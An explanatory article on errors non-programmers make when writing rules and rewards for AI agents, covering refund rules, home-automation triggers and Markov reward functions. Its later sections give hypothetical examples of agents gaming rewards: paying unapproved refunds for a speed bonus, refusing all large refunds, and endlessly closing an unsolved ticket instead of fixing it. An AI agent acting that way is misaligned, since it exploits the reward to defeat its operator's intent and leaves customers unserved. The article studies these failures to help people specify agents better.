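# Errors that people without technical training make when they write rules and rewards for AI agents

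## Who writes instructions for AI agents, and in what form

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it for somebody. In 2026 the word usually means software built around a large language model (a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it) and connected to other programs that let it search a company's files, answer a customer or pay out money. Robots that fetch coffee are agents too, as are simpler devices such as thermostats. Programmers used to write the instructions for these systems. In 2025 and 2026 sellers of office, shop and home software opened much of that work to people who have never programmed. The agents then follow those people's instructions when they aren't there to explain what they meant.

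An agent's operator is the person or business that sets it up and writes its instructions. The operator is rarely the company that trained the model. For example, a shop may run an agent on a model made by OpenAI or Google. The specification is whatever the author gives the agent to state what it should do, whether instructions, rules, goals or rewards. The author's intent is the behaviour she wants, whether or not she wrote it down.

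AI researchers often use "specification" more broadly. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) include the training algorithm and the environment in which an agent learns, because they are writing about the designer of the whole system. They define misspecification as a mistake the designer makes in implementing the task specification, which leaves a gap between the designer's intention and the implementation. An operator controls far less, since the model is already trained, but can leave the same kind of gap. A specification is misspecified when even an agent that fulfils it as well as possible would not behave as the author wanted. Organisations have the same problem, which Kenton and colleagues describe with a phrase from 1975, "rewarding A, while hoping for B".

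Kenton and colleagues list several things that "what the author wants" could mean, including a person's instructions, her expressed intentions, the preferences her choices reveal, and her wellbeing. Intent, as used here, includes both her instructions and wishes she never wrote down. It does not extend to her wellbeing, because an author can intend something that is bad for her.

Take an invented example. The owner of an online shop sets up an agent to handle refund requests, and she writes two lines for it:

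> Refunds above $100 need a manager's approval.
>
> Refund premium customers at once.

She also means to allow refunds only within 30 days. She does not write that down.

An AI agent can use an author's instructions in one of three ways, depending on the system. A language model may interpret them anew for each customer, or a platform may run them as fixed if-then rules. In the third kind of system, the author assigns points to outcomes and the agent works out what to do.

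### Plain-language instructions

When an operator writes instructions in ordinary language, the software puts them into the model's input together with the customer's message, and the model produces a reply or a command to another program based on both. No intermediate step fixes what the words mean. The model interprets terms such as "premium" and "at once" in each conversation, and its interpretation may differ from one conversation to the next.

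Several large providers now market building AI agents as something any office worker can do. In Google's Workspace Studio, announced in *Now available* (2025), a user can type "every Friday, ping me to update my tracker" and the Gemini model creates the automation. Google says that these agents, unlike "simple, rule-based automation", can reason through problems and adapt to new information. Microsoft's *Create an agent in Copilot Chat* describes Agent Builder as a tool for business users with no programming experience. OpenAI followed in April 2026 with shared agents for teams, now generally available in the Business, Enterprise and Edu versions of ChatGPT. According to *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), the operator describes a job or uploads a file, and ChatGPT helps to define the steps, connect the tools and test the result.

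In that last case, the operator may not write the final instructions. OpenAI's *Building workspace agents in ChatGPT to complete repeatable, end-to-end work* starts with a short request for an agent that prepares for sales meetings by checking the calendar for tomorrow's customer meetings and leaving out internal ones. From this request, the builder's model can draft the agent's profile, choose its apps and write its instructions. The agent then follows the model's expanded version of the person's few sentences.

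All of this information comes from the sellers, whose pages show whom the products are meant for but include little about who uses them or how well it goes. OpenAI quotes an executive at the software company Rippling, who says a sales consultant there built an agent from start to finish without an engineering team, but this is weak evidence because OpenAI chose the testimonial for its own launch.

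The product closest to the refund example comes from Gorgias, which sells customer-support software to online shops. Its operators write two kinds of text, which Gorgias calls guidance and skills. Guidance is reference material, such as which payment methods the shop accepts. Gorgias' *Create guidance to give AI Agent knowledge about your business* compares it to an internal article that the agent looks up when a question seems relevant. A skill is a set of steps that the agent follows when it detects a particular type of request. Gorgias' *Best practices for writing skills* gives a model skill for returns. WHEN a shopper asks to return an order, IF the order is 15 days old or less, THEN the agent tells the shopper that the order is eligible, sends a link to the return portal and explains that a prepaid label will follow by email; IF the order is older, THEN the agent says that it falls outside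 the return window. The page also shows a run-on sentence with much the same content, marked as the wrong way to write a skill.

A language model interprets this text, even though the capital letters make it look like a program. Gorgias' test for a good instruction is that if it would confuse a new teammate, it will confuse the agent. Written instructions alone do not let a skill cancel an order or create a return. The shop must first set up a corresponding action in the software and then refer to it at the right step.

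Programmers also write instructions in plain language, the same form a shop owner without technical training would use. Many keep instruction files, which are text files of standing instructions, such as AGENTS.md or a skill's SKILL.md, that a coding agent reads before it starts work.

### If-then rules

An if-then rule pairs a trigger with an action, and researchers call writing such rules trigger-action programming. When the trigger occurs, a platform checks any further conditions and, if they are met, carries out the action the same way every time. *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (Chan, Gharat and colleagues, 2026) names IFTTT, Zapier, Home Assistant and Microsoft Power Automate as the platforms that made these rules popular.

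Most of the difficulty of this form comes from the distinction between events and states. An event happens at a moment, such as the door opening, while a state lasts, such as the door being open. A typical rule uses an event as its trigger and may add states as conditions, as in "if the front door opens and the stove is on, remind me". This example comes from Chan and colleagues, who built a research system that turns spoken-style requests into small programs. The door sensor reports only whether the door is open, and the system checks it at fixed intervals, so the program has to store the previous reading and compare it with the current one. If the door was closed at the last check and is open now, and the stove is on, the program sends the reminder. Without the comparison, the condition would be met at every check for as long as the door stayed open with the stove on.

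Until recently, people who automated their homes with Home Assistant, free software for controlling household devices, began a rule by picking a device entry, one of its states and a type of trigger. *2026.7*, the notes for the July release (Frenck, 2026), describes how a rule with a plain state trigger may fail to fire the second time the same event happens, because the state did not change in the way the person who wrote the rule expected. The new default is a menu of triggers named for the events people care about, such as a temperature crossing a threshold or a battery running low. People can now write "When the bedroom drops below 18°C, turn on the heating" without knowing how the software works. Rules written the old way still work as before, but any flaws in them remain until someone rewrites them.

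Shop owners have a similar tool in Shopify Flow. Shopify defines a trigger as an event that starts the workflow, such as the creation of a new order. A condition then determines whether the actions run, and the owner can add a separate branch for when the condition is false. Shopify warns in *Creating workflows manually or from a template* that some details of an order, such as its fraud risk, may not exist yet when the order is created. It advises owners who care about risk to start the workflow from the "Order risk analyzed" trigger instead.

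Since December 2025, the owner has been able to have Shopify's AI assistant, Sidekick, draft the automation instead of assembling the parts by hand. According to Shopify's *Create Flow automations with Sidekick* (2025), she describes what she wants, such as a "small" tag on every order with fewer than three line items, and Sidekick produces the trigger, conditions and actions. The draft stays inactive until she turns it on. Shopify tells her to review and test it because Sidekick might omit "business-specific logic" in complex workflows.

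AWS, Amazon's cloud business, applies the same idea to limits on what an agent may do. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* gives the example of a sentence that allows a refund agent to process refunds of less than $500. The service converts the sentence into Cedar, a formal language for access rules. Cedar blocks any action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. Such a rule doesn't change the agent's instructions. It blocks a forbidden payment at an AWS gateway, whatever the model has concluded. The service is less suited to beginners than the example suggests, because the conversion works only after somebody has deployed the gateway and a policy engine.

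These translation tools blur the line between plain language and if-then rules, but instructions also differ in when a model interprets them. Sidekick, the AWS service and the system of Chan and colleagues turn the author's words into a fixed rule once, at the time of writing. A misreading then recurs identically in every case, but the author or a checking program could find it in the rule. A model interprets a Gorgias skill again in each conversation, so a misreading can appear in one conversation and not in the next.

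### Reward rules

A reward rule adds or subtracts points when a condition holds. The reward rules together form the reward function, and the agent's task is to collect as many points as it can. The person who writes the rules does not specify how the agent should do this.

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. Ayalew, Wang and colleagues, in *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, presented at a robotics conference in March 2025, set out its parts:

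- A state is the whole situation at a given moment, as far as the agent's description of the world captures it: the robot is in the kitchen, the person is in the bedroom. (In an if-then rule, a state is just one such lasting fact.)
- An action is something the agent can do, such as going to the porch. A transition function gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another.
- The reward is the number of points attached to being in a state.
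- The discount factor, written γ, is a number that makes later points count for less. With γ between 0 and 1, the total that the agent tries to make large is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on.

A policy states what the agent does in each situation, and an optimal policy is one that collects the most discounted reward on average.

The discount can change which goal the agent pursues. Ayalew and colleagues used γ = 0.92 when they timed their system, and they gave goals 1, 3 or 5 points according to priority. At that rate, a 5-point goal seven steps away is worth about 2.8 points, slightly less than a 3-point goal that the robot can reach immediately.

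A simplified version of one of their household tasks shows how a robot's behaviour follows from the points it earns. The robot should stay in the kitchen but avoid a person who wanders about the house. It always knows where the person is, and it gets 5 points for each moment in a room without the person and 1 point for each moment in the kitchen. It therefore earns 6 points a moment alone in the kitchen, 5 alone in any other room, and 1 in the kitchen with the person. The optimal policy is to leave when the person walks in and come back once the kitchen is empty, even though nobody wrote either instruction.

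If a program has the transition probabilities, it can compute a good policy in advance, which is called planning. Otherwise the agent has to learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Companies also use reinforcement learning on language models. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a version in which a grader scores each candidate response and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

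The people who write rewards on commercial fine-tuning services are mostly developers. On Amazon Bedrock, customers can set the reward with either Python code that computes a score or written instructions for a second model that acts as judge. According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, the judge's instructions should include evaluation criteria and scoring guidelines, so a person could in principle write a reward in English. They would still need a training dataset and a cloud account with the right permissions, and setting these up is developers' work in any ordinary business. OpenAI is closing its counterpart service, which no longer accepts new users. A customer's forum post, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes a notice that active customers can start training jobs only until 6 January 2027.

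People without technical training influence rewards indirectly, through the preferences they express. In *On Specification Data*, a July 2025 talk, Booth says that experts write reward functions, while non-experts supply preferences from which a training program learns a reward function. Someone who picks the better of two answers helps shape a reward, but she doesn't write it and can't read it back to check whether it matches what she meant. None of the providers' descriptions of the no-code products mentions a place where the shop owner could award points for a quick refund or deduct them for an unapproved one.

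The exception is a research prototype by Ayalew and colleagues, who knew of no earlier attempt to let end users specify a Markov decision process directly. They built two interfaces in which the user programs a simulated household robot by dragging coloured blocks into place. In one, the user chooses the goals, the actions the robot may try and the features of the world it should take into account. In the other, the user states only the goals, and the software fills in every available action and state. Neither interface asks for numbers, because the researchers reasoned that even experts struggle to assign sensible rewards. Instead, the user marks each goal as high, medium or low priority, and the software converts the mark into points.

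## Theory of rules: the kinds of error and which of them logic can show

Most of the theory about faulty rules comes from research on home automation, where people without technical training were writing if-then rules years before they were instructing language models. In *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces*, Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner (2019) collected nine kinds of error from earlier studies. They define an error as any case, other than a bug in the platform itself, in which the platform does something other than what the user intended. Because this definition refers to intent, it doesn't settle whether a program could find an error by examining the rules alone, which is possible for only some of the kinds.

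### Nine kinds of error

Palekar and colleagues illustrate each kind with a household rule. The examples are researchers' illustrations, not records of mistakes in real homes.

- Missing reversal (in their terms, "lack of action reversal"): the author writes half of a pair of rules and forgets the other half. A rule turns the lights on at 6 p.m., and no rule turns them off at midnight.
- Rule interaction ("feature interaction"): two rules call for incompatible results. One locks all the doors at night and the other unlocks the door when somebody comes home, so after a late arrival it is unclear whether the door should be locked.
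- Rule chaining ("feature chaining"): the action of one rule sets off another. A rule that sends its owner an email will fire any rule that starts when she receives one.
- Event+event: the trigger joins two events. "If I arrive at work and it is 9am, then send myself an email" should tell the author that she was on time, but it works only if she walks in at the instant the clock reaches nine.
- State+state: the trigger joins two states, as in "if the door is open and the light is on". It is unclear whether the platform should act once, when both become true, or go on acting for as long as both stay true.
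- Missing trigger: the author leaves out a condition. "If it is 11pm, turn off the porch light" lacks "and I am home", so she returns from a late night to a dark porch.
- Missing action: a rule locks the front and back doors at 9 p.m., but its author forgot the basement door.
- Secrecy violation: private information reaches a wider audience, as when a rule posts the contents of private messages as a public Facebook status.
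- Integrity violation: a source that the owner has little reason to trust controls something that matters to her. For example, a new Instagram photo by anyone in the area turns on a light in her house.

Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, explain that a rule with two events joined by "and" would almost never run, because both events would have to happen at exactly the same moment. One example is a rule that begins "if the doorbell rings and the sun sets". People can still understand it as "if the doorbell rings around sunset", which may be why they write such rules.

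Huang and Cakmak also separate actions by how they end. Sending an email is over at once, brewing coffee stops by itself, and turning on a light has an effect that lasts until something reverses it. People can make the mistake of leaving out the reversal only with the last kind of action. The mistake is easier to make when the trigger is itself a state, because someone who writes "if it is between 3 and 4 p.m., turn the lights on" may expect the lights to go off at four.

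These confusions have persisted since the early platforms. Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025), in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, write that non-programmers often mistake events for states. Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, offer an alternative to the list of nine, with ten classes of error that concern control flow, timing and users' mistaken expectations. Neither list covers the errors specific to reward rules.

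### Eight platforms in January 2019

Palekar and colleagues then tested whether eight commercial products let people make these errors: Amazon Alexa, automate.io, Google Home, IFTTT, Microsoft Flow, SmartRules, Stringify and Zapier, in the versions available on 21 January 2019. Two researchers independently tried a set of example rules on each product and settled disagreements by discussion. No customers took part, so the results show which errors each interface allowed but not how often people made them.

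All eight tools accepted rules with a missing reversal, rules that interacted and rules that leaked private information. Only Stringify and SmartRules deliberately prevented any kind of error, and both prevented the same two, event+event and state+state. Stringify showed an error message when the user tried to save such a rule. SmartRules offered only two forms of trigger, "IF any of these event triggers are true" and "WHILE all of these state triggers are true", so users could not build the faulty combinations.

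On the other six products, people could not make these two errors because the interface lacked a feature needed to make them. IFTTT, for instance, did not let a user join two triggers. Palekar and colleagues marked missing triggers as "not applicable" on five of the eight platforms because of the same limitation. If a user has no way to add "and I am home" to a rule, leaving it out does not count as her error, but her porch light still goes out while she is away. A product can therefore score well on this test and serve its users badly, and the researchers acknowledge that missing features also make a platform less useful.

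The inspection is too old to describe these products in 2026. The error categories that Palekar and colleagues based on it are less dated, because they depend on what a rule contains rather than on who sells the software.

### Proof and suspicion

Palekar and colleagues sorted the nine kinds of error into three groups. Software can detect and prevent event+event and state+state rules. It can detect missing reversals, interactions, chains and violations of secrecy or integrity, but whether it should prevent them depends on what the user intended. It can neither detect nor prevent missing triggers and missing actions, because a rule with a forgotten condition looks like a complete one.

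This grouping fails to separate proof from suspicion, because "detect" covers both. Detecting an event+event rule proves that the rule will almost never run. But when a program detects a missing reversal, it has only found, for example, a rule that turns the lights on and no rule that turns them off, and the author may prefer to use the switch. Palekar and colleagues suggest looking for missing reversals by comparing a user's rules with those of many other users, which could show that a mistake is likely but could not prove one.

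| Kind of error | Group in 2019 | What the rules can establish | What depends on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event+event | Detectable, preventable | The rule will almost never run | Nothing, provided she wanted it to run |
| State+state | Detectable, preventable | The wording has two readings, unless the platform fixes one | Which reading she wants |
| Missing reversal | Detectable only | No rule undoes the action | Whether she wants a rule to undo it |
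| Rule interaction | Detectable only | Two rules can call for opposite results | Which of them should prevail |
| Rule chaining | Detectable only | One rule can set off another | Whether she wants the chain |
| Secrecy violation | Detectable only | Private information can reach more people | Whether she wants to share it |
| Integrity violation | Detectable only | A less trusted source can control the action | Whether she accepts that |
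| Missing trigger or action | Neither | Nothing | Whether she left something out |

State+state rules belong less clearly in the first group. Huang and Cakmak assume that such a rule runs once, as soon as all the states are true. If a platform adopts this convention and tells its users about it, the rule has one definite meaning and is faulty only if its author expected something else.

A program that checks rules for security problems can flag many that are unlikely to cause serious harm. Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020), in *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, collected 732 rules from 28 IFTTT users recruited on home-automation forums. Four researchers labelled every trigger and action by who could observe it and who could cause it. A program then flagged each rule that could pass information to a wider audience (a secrecy violation) or let a less trusted source control a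 more trusted action (an integrity violation). It flagged about 57% of the rules. After looking at the rules in context, including details such as their titles, the researchers judged that only about a tenth of those flagged for secrecy could cause harm by revealing information, and just under a fifth of those flagged for integrity posed a serious risk.

The program was not necessarily wrong about the flow of information. Some rules lacked a fact it needed, such as who else could open a particular Google Sheet, and it flagged those rules if any plausible answer would be a violation. In other cases the information did flow as the program reported but did no harm. Harm is an imperfect stand-in for intent, since a harmless rule can still differ from what its owner meant. Even so, a flag of this kind is a reason to look at the rule and doesn't prove that it contains an error.

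An older tool, TrigGen, seems to contradict the claim that software cannot detect missing triggers. In *Automatic Trigger Generation for Rule-based Smart Homes*, Nandi and Ernst (2016) tested it on 96 rules for openHAB, a free home-automation system, and it reported missing triggers in 77. They call the people who wrote these rules end users, but openHAB users write a rule's action in a Java-like programming language, and Palekar and colleagues class the system as one for technically skilled programmers.

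One of the rules was apparently meant to stop the house from being marked "away" and "sleeping" at the same time. It ran whenever "away" changed, and switched "sleeping" off if "away" was on. It did not run when "sleeping" changed, so somebody could still set "sleeping" while the house was marked "away". TrigGen finds such gaps by listing every device state that the action reads and checking whether a change in that state would start the rule. This works because the rule's author has in effect given the relevant conditions twice, in the triggers and in the action. Nandi and Ernst assume that the action is correct, so their tool uses it as a statement of the author's intent.

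A missing trigger is also a different error from the one in the porch light rule. An openHAB rule runs when any one of its triggers occurs, so a missing trigger makes it run too seldom. The porch light rule runs too often because the light's owner left out a restriction. Nothing else in her rule refers to whether she is home, so TrigGen's method would have nothing to compare.

### Two sets of behaviour

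Set notation makes the difference between proof and suspicion exact. For a given situation that an agent can meet, such as a particular customer asking for a particular sum, let S be the set of behaviours that the rules allow and I the set that the author wants. The set I has at least one member, because the author wants the agent to do something, even if only to wait. It can have several, since she may be equally content with different responses.

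The two sets can fail to match in three ways:

- S = ∅. The rules conflict, and no behaviour obeys them all. Whatever I contains, S contains none of it, so the rules are wrong for every author.
- S \ I ≠ ∅, meaning that some behaviour is in S and outside I. The rules let through something the author does not want, because she has omitted a condition, action or exception that would have ruled it out.
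- I \ S ≠ ∅, meaning that some behaviour is in I and outside S. The rules forbid something the author wants, so they are too restrictive.

A specification is underspecified when it allows the behaviour its writer wants but also allows other behaviour. It is misspecified when it allows some behaviour, but none that the writer wants. It is overspecified when it allows only the behaviour the writer wants but uses more words or rules than it needs.

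Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses a similar pair of tests for specifications of computer programs. A specification is sound if it rejects no correct program, which puts all of I inside S. It is complete if it rejects every incorrect one, which puts all of S inside I. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". But an empty result meets both requirements even when the lists share elements. Researchers exposed the gap with a method that takes correct pairs of inputs and outputs, alters the outputs and checks whether the specification rejects the altered pairs. The method needs the correct outputs as a sample of I, which the specification alone does not supply.

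On a platform that runs fixed if-then rules, S normally contains a single behaviour, because the platform does one thing in each situation. If that behaviour is outside I, then S includes an unwanted behaviour and excludes every wanted one, so the second and third mismatches occur together. The repair shows which kind of mistake the author made. The owner of the porch light has to add a condition, while the worker who wanted an email for arriving on time has to broaden the trigger.

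### The refund rules, case by case

The shop owner wrote that refunds above $100 need a manager's approval and that the agent should refund premium customers at once. Suppose a premium customer asks for a refund above $100 and no manager has approved it yet. The agent can pay immediately, hold the request and ask a manager, or refuse.

| Customer and amount | Allowed by the approval rule | Allowed by the premium rule | S |
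|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $50 | Pay, ask or refuse | Pay, ask or refuse | Pay, ask or refuse |
| Ordinary, $150 | Ask or refuse | Pay, ask or refuse | Ask or refuse |
| Premium, $50 | Pay, ask or refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Premium, $150 | Ask or refuse | Pay | None |

A program can find the conflict by searching for one combination of customer and amount that leaves S empty, such as a premium customer who asks for $150. The program needs no information about what the owner wants, but it needs a fixed reading of "at once", since the conflict disappears if the phrase means "as soon as a manager has approved". It also needs information about which situations can arise, because a premium customer would never ask for $150 back in a shop where nothing costs more than $80.

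The first row of the table has a less obvious problem. Neither line tells the agent to refund ordinary customers, so an agent that refused them all would break no rule. This owner would be dismayed, but a shop that refunded only premium members could use the same two lines and intend that result.

The owner also wanted to allow refunds only within 30 days, but this limit never comes up in the analysis. Neither rule mentions the age of an order, so all four rows are the same on day 5 and day 45. If a premium customer asks for $50 on day 45, S contains only "pay" and I contains only "refuse". Trying a thousand different order ages would give the same row each time, with no contradiction.

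### Why omissions depend on intent

Suppose a competitor across the street has written the same two lines but is happy to refund an order of any age. A checker that sees only the text must give both shops the same result. If it reports a missing time limit, it is wrong about the competitor, and if it doesn't, it is wrong about the first owner. A more capable checker would have the same problem, because the argument doesn't depend on how the checker works. Choosing at random doesn't help either, since both shops would then have the same chance of a warning. But a report that the two lines conflict is correct for both shops.

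The same reasoning applies to missing actions and rules that are too strict. A rule that omits the basement door is an error if the household forgot the door, but not if they leave it unlocked for a lodger. Lahiri gives the programming example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One person wants 1, 2, 3, 4, while another wants 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed. Lahiri concludes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

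The argument requires that two different intents be possible, and in some narrow cases only one is. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where the people concerned want only that the output be (x + y) mod 256 for inputs x and y. A program could check all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. That check would show whether the circuit does what they want, because somebody has already stated the whole intent. If they also care about the circuit's speed or power consumption, the check is no longer enough.

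Krentsel and colleagues, who write about software built by AI agents, give three reasons why nobody can generally certify that written requirements match what people want. People find it easier to judge a concrete result than to state the rule behind it, they change their minds when they see how a system behaves, and there are too many situations for anyone to judge each in advance. For example, a business owner whose agent issues refunds may realise that she wants a human to approve large ones only after the agent has paid out its first four-figure sum. She may have had no preference about this before that payment, in which case even a checker that knew all her preferences would have found nothing missing from her rules.

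Krentsel and colleagues also doubt that adding reviewers solves the problem. Reviewers who work from the same written requirements may check the result more thoroughly, but they get no new evidence about what people wanted.

### What common patterns and common sense can add

Checkers can catch real omissions by using evidence about what people usually want, which goes beyond the text of the rules. If most people who automate their lights write one rule to turn them on and another to turn them off, a platform can prompt a user who has written only one of them to consider the other. A language model trained on text about many shops may well flag a refund rule that has no deadline.

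Suppose 1,000 people write a rule to turn on the lights at 6 p.m. but no rule to turn them off, 900 because they forgot and 100 because they prefer to use the switch. A checker that has these proportions but no information about the individuals can warn everyone, which produces 100 false alarms, or warn nobody, which leaves 900 mistakes. Warning everyone is clearly better if a warning causes little trouble. More data about other people would make the estimate of 900 more accurate but would not identify the 100.

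A language model's guesses are less steady than such a count. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers took 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, left some out of the instructions, and measured whether models met them anyway. The models often did, but not consistently, and this unrequested behaviour was more likely to get worse when the model changed to a new version. Although the models were carrying out instructions rather than checking them, the result counts against relying on a model to fill in whatever the author left out.

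Guessing that something is missing is also easier than guessing what it is. Gorgias' sample skill for returns, which an owner might well copy, uses a limit of 15 days. A model that supplied the same figure for the shop in the example would refuse customers whom the owner means to refund on day 20. This would replace the omission with a rule that is too strict. Krentsel and colleagues raise the general difficulty that a substitute for human judgement, having learned from past decisions, may match all of them and still differ from human judgement on a new case.

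### When a conflict is a deliberate exception

Conflicts between rules may also be deliberate. Someone who writes that the doors lock at night and unlock when a resident comes home may intend the second rule as an exception to the first. A warning would then annoy them even though they made no mistake.

Whether her rules conflict depends on how the platform interprets them. If "lock the doors at night" means a single command at nightfall, they don't conflict, because the doors lock then and unlock later when the resident arrives. If it means the doors must stay locked until morning, the two rules cannot both hold after a late arrival. Some languages resolve such cases with a rule of precedence. In AWS's Cedar, for example, prohibitions override permissions. Under a convention like this, S is not empty, and a checker that applies the convention will find no conflict.

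Without such a convention, an author who intends an exception has not written it down. No behaviour obeys both of her rules as they stand, so a checker is right to report a conflict. Logic can show that the rules need repair, but not which one should give way, because that depends on what the author intends. One shop owner may want premium customers to skip the manager's approval, while another may want approval for every large payment, whoever the customer is.

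This defence applies only to checkers that prove a conflict. TrigGen uses a cruder test and warns whenever two rules change the same device. It warned of conflicts in 18 of the 96 openHAB rules, and Nandi and Ernst judged seven of those warnings to be false alarms.

*SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to apply written policies, gives operators some reason for caution about leaving an exception unwritten and trusting a language model to infer it. When a policy consisted of base rules and exceptions, most models made the largest share of their errors on the exceptions, often because they did not revise a first judgement when an exception applied. A model that has to infer an exception has less to go on than these models, which had the exceptions in the text.

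### What a checker has to work with

How much a checker can establish about a rule depends on what it has besides the rule's text. It may have nothing else, or it may also have the platform's semantics (the exact meaning the platform gives each rule), a model of the physical world, a collection of other people's rules, or access to the author.

An error is logic-detectable if the rules and their stated meaning are enough to establish it, but a particular checker may still miss it. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) describes a store of twelve rules for a coding agent. The researchers asked two language models which existing rules would conflict with a new one about preserving data types. The new rule clashed with an existing rule about invalid input, and neither model noticed in any of five attempts. The clash showed up when the researchers reran a recorded input, and a calculation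 that used to give 29.75 ended in an error. The two rules had no words in common. The paper grants that a careful reader of the texts could in principle have found the clash. The test covered only one store of rules and one prompt.

The platform's semantics determine whether a state+state rule runs once or repeatedly, and which of two opposed commands wins. A checker that accounts for these semantics can still miss some interactions, because they happen through the air of a room. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Physical Inter-rule Vulnerabilities in IoT Services*, give the example of one rule that turns on a heater below 20°C and another that opens a window above 25°C. The rules share no device, so a checker can connect them only if it has been given the fact that heaters warm rooms.

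Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 to match devices to their effects on the surroundings, using the descriptions of 60 official SmartThings apps rather than rules written by householders. Its accuracy was 93.3% without doors and windows and 83.3% with them. It did well on main effects and badly on side effects, such as an air conditioner drying the air. Newer models may well identify more side effects, but they still could not determine from the rules alone whether a heater and a window are in the same room. Someone who knew the layout could find that a rule turning on the heater sets off a rule opening the window, but the owner may want this, since opening a window is a reasonable response to an overheated room.

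Only the author can say whether she wants it. The argument about the two shops doesn't apply to a checker that asks her, because owners who wrote identical rules can give different answers.

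## Theory of rewards: how a reward function goes wrong

A program can prove that the shop owner's two written rules conflict, but if she awards points for the same two wishes instead, there is no contradiction to find. The agent adds up the points and does whatever earns the most.

Researchers developed the theory of errors in reward functions for people who design learning systems, and they wrote or invented the functions it discusses. None came from an operator without technical training, but the arithmetic is the same no matter who chooses the numbers.

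### Why conflicting rewards raise no alarm

Suppose the owner writes two reward rules:

- +5 for a refund paid within a minute of the request
- −3 for a refund above $100 paid without a manager's approval

A manager takes an hour to approve a refund. When a customer asks for $150, paying at once earns the agent 2 points, the 5-point bonus for speed minus the 3-point penalty for skipping approval. Asking the manager earns 0, because the refund comes too late for the bonus and incurs no penalty. The agent therefore skips the approval. If the owner raises the penalty to 6, paying at once earns −1, and the agent no longer does it.

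The software reports no error in either case. When the possible states and actions are finite in number and the discount factor γ is below 1, an optimal policy always exists. Discounting keeps every total finite: if no step earns more than 5 points and γ is 0.9, no policy can earn more than 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. Each action in each state then has a definite worth, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write as

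q\*(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ · max q\*(s′, a′)).

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states. An optimal policy picks the action with the highest q\* in every state. When the number of actions is finite, there is always a highest value, although two actions may tie for it.

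For written rules, an empty S (the set of allowed behaviours) proved that the rules contained an error. Under a reward function, S is the set of optimal behaviours, which is never empty, so a checker can't use that test. It can still find some faults by logic, such as a reward that is never given because its condition can never hold. But when two reward rules conflict, the sizes of their rewards determine which one prevails, and no one is alerted to the conflict.

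Professional developers have a related problem when they train a robot on the sum of several reward terms. A change to the policy that increases one term may decrease another, and *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) notes that adding the terms into a single number often hides these conflicts.

### A price or a prohibition

The agent accepts a penalty of 3 whenever the bonus is worth more, so it issues large refunds without approval during the first minute. After that, the bonus is gone and an unapproved refund earns −3, so the agent holds the payment back. The owner's approval rule would therefore work only for customers whom the agent had been slow to serve.

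She may want exactly that. She might have chosen 3 because she thinks a prompt refund is worth more than a manager's check. But she might instead have meant that no large refund should ever go out unapproved, and chosen 3 because it looked severe enough. As with the missing time limit, a reader cannot tell from the rules alone which reason she had.

An owner who wants to set a price for damage still has to find the right one. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) cite earlier researchers on how hard it is to put a meaningful dollar figure on a scuffed wall.

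To turn the penalty into a prohibition, the owner has to make it larger than anything the agent could gain by breaking the rule. A penalty of 6 does this until she adds another bonus. Suppose she later decides to give 2 extra points when a refund paid within a minute goes to a premium customer:

| Response to a premium customer who asks for $150 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 6 | Penalty of 6 and premium bonus of 2 |
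|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once, without approval | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Ask the manager, pay after an hour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new bonus makes unapproved payments the best choice again for premium customers, even though she has not changed the approval rule. In the table, asking the manager and refusing also both earn 0 when the penalty is 6 and there is no premium bonus, so an agent that refused every large refund would have an optimal policy. If she wants approved refunds to go out, she has to reward them too.

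In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) investigates constrained optimisation as a more direct way to state what an agent should do. The designer states a requirement separately from the reward, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the requirement. A complete ban on unapproved large refunds would then hold no matter what bonuses the owner added. Contradictions would also become visible again. If she also required the agent to pay every request within a minute, no policy could meet both requirements when somebody asked for $150, and the software could report the conflict.

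### Rewards that the agent can collect in a loop

A program can detect some errors only if it has a model of how the world responds to the agent. For example, a help desk agent might earn 1 point for closing a ticket. If the customer's problem is unsolved, the ticket reopens at the next step and the agent can close it again. Solving the problem for good earns 3 points in total. The discount factor is 0.9.

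An agent that never solves the problem can close the ticket at every second step. Two steps of discounting multiply a reward by 0.9² = 0.81, so the agent earns

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + 0.81³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

This is more than the 3 points for a solution, and the running total passes 3 at the fifth closing. The agent faces the same choice each time the ticket reopens, so the optimal policy is never to solve the problem. This result depends on the discount factor, which the owner may not know exists. With a discount factor of 0.8, the loop earns only 1/(1 − 0.64), about 2.78, so solving the problem earns more.

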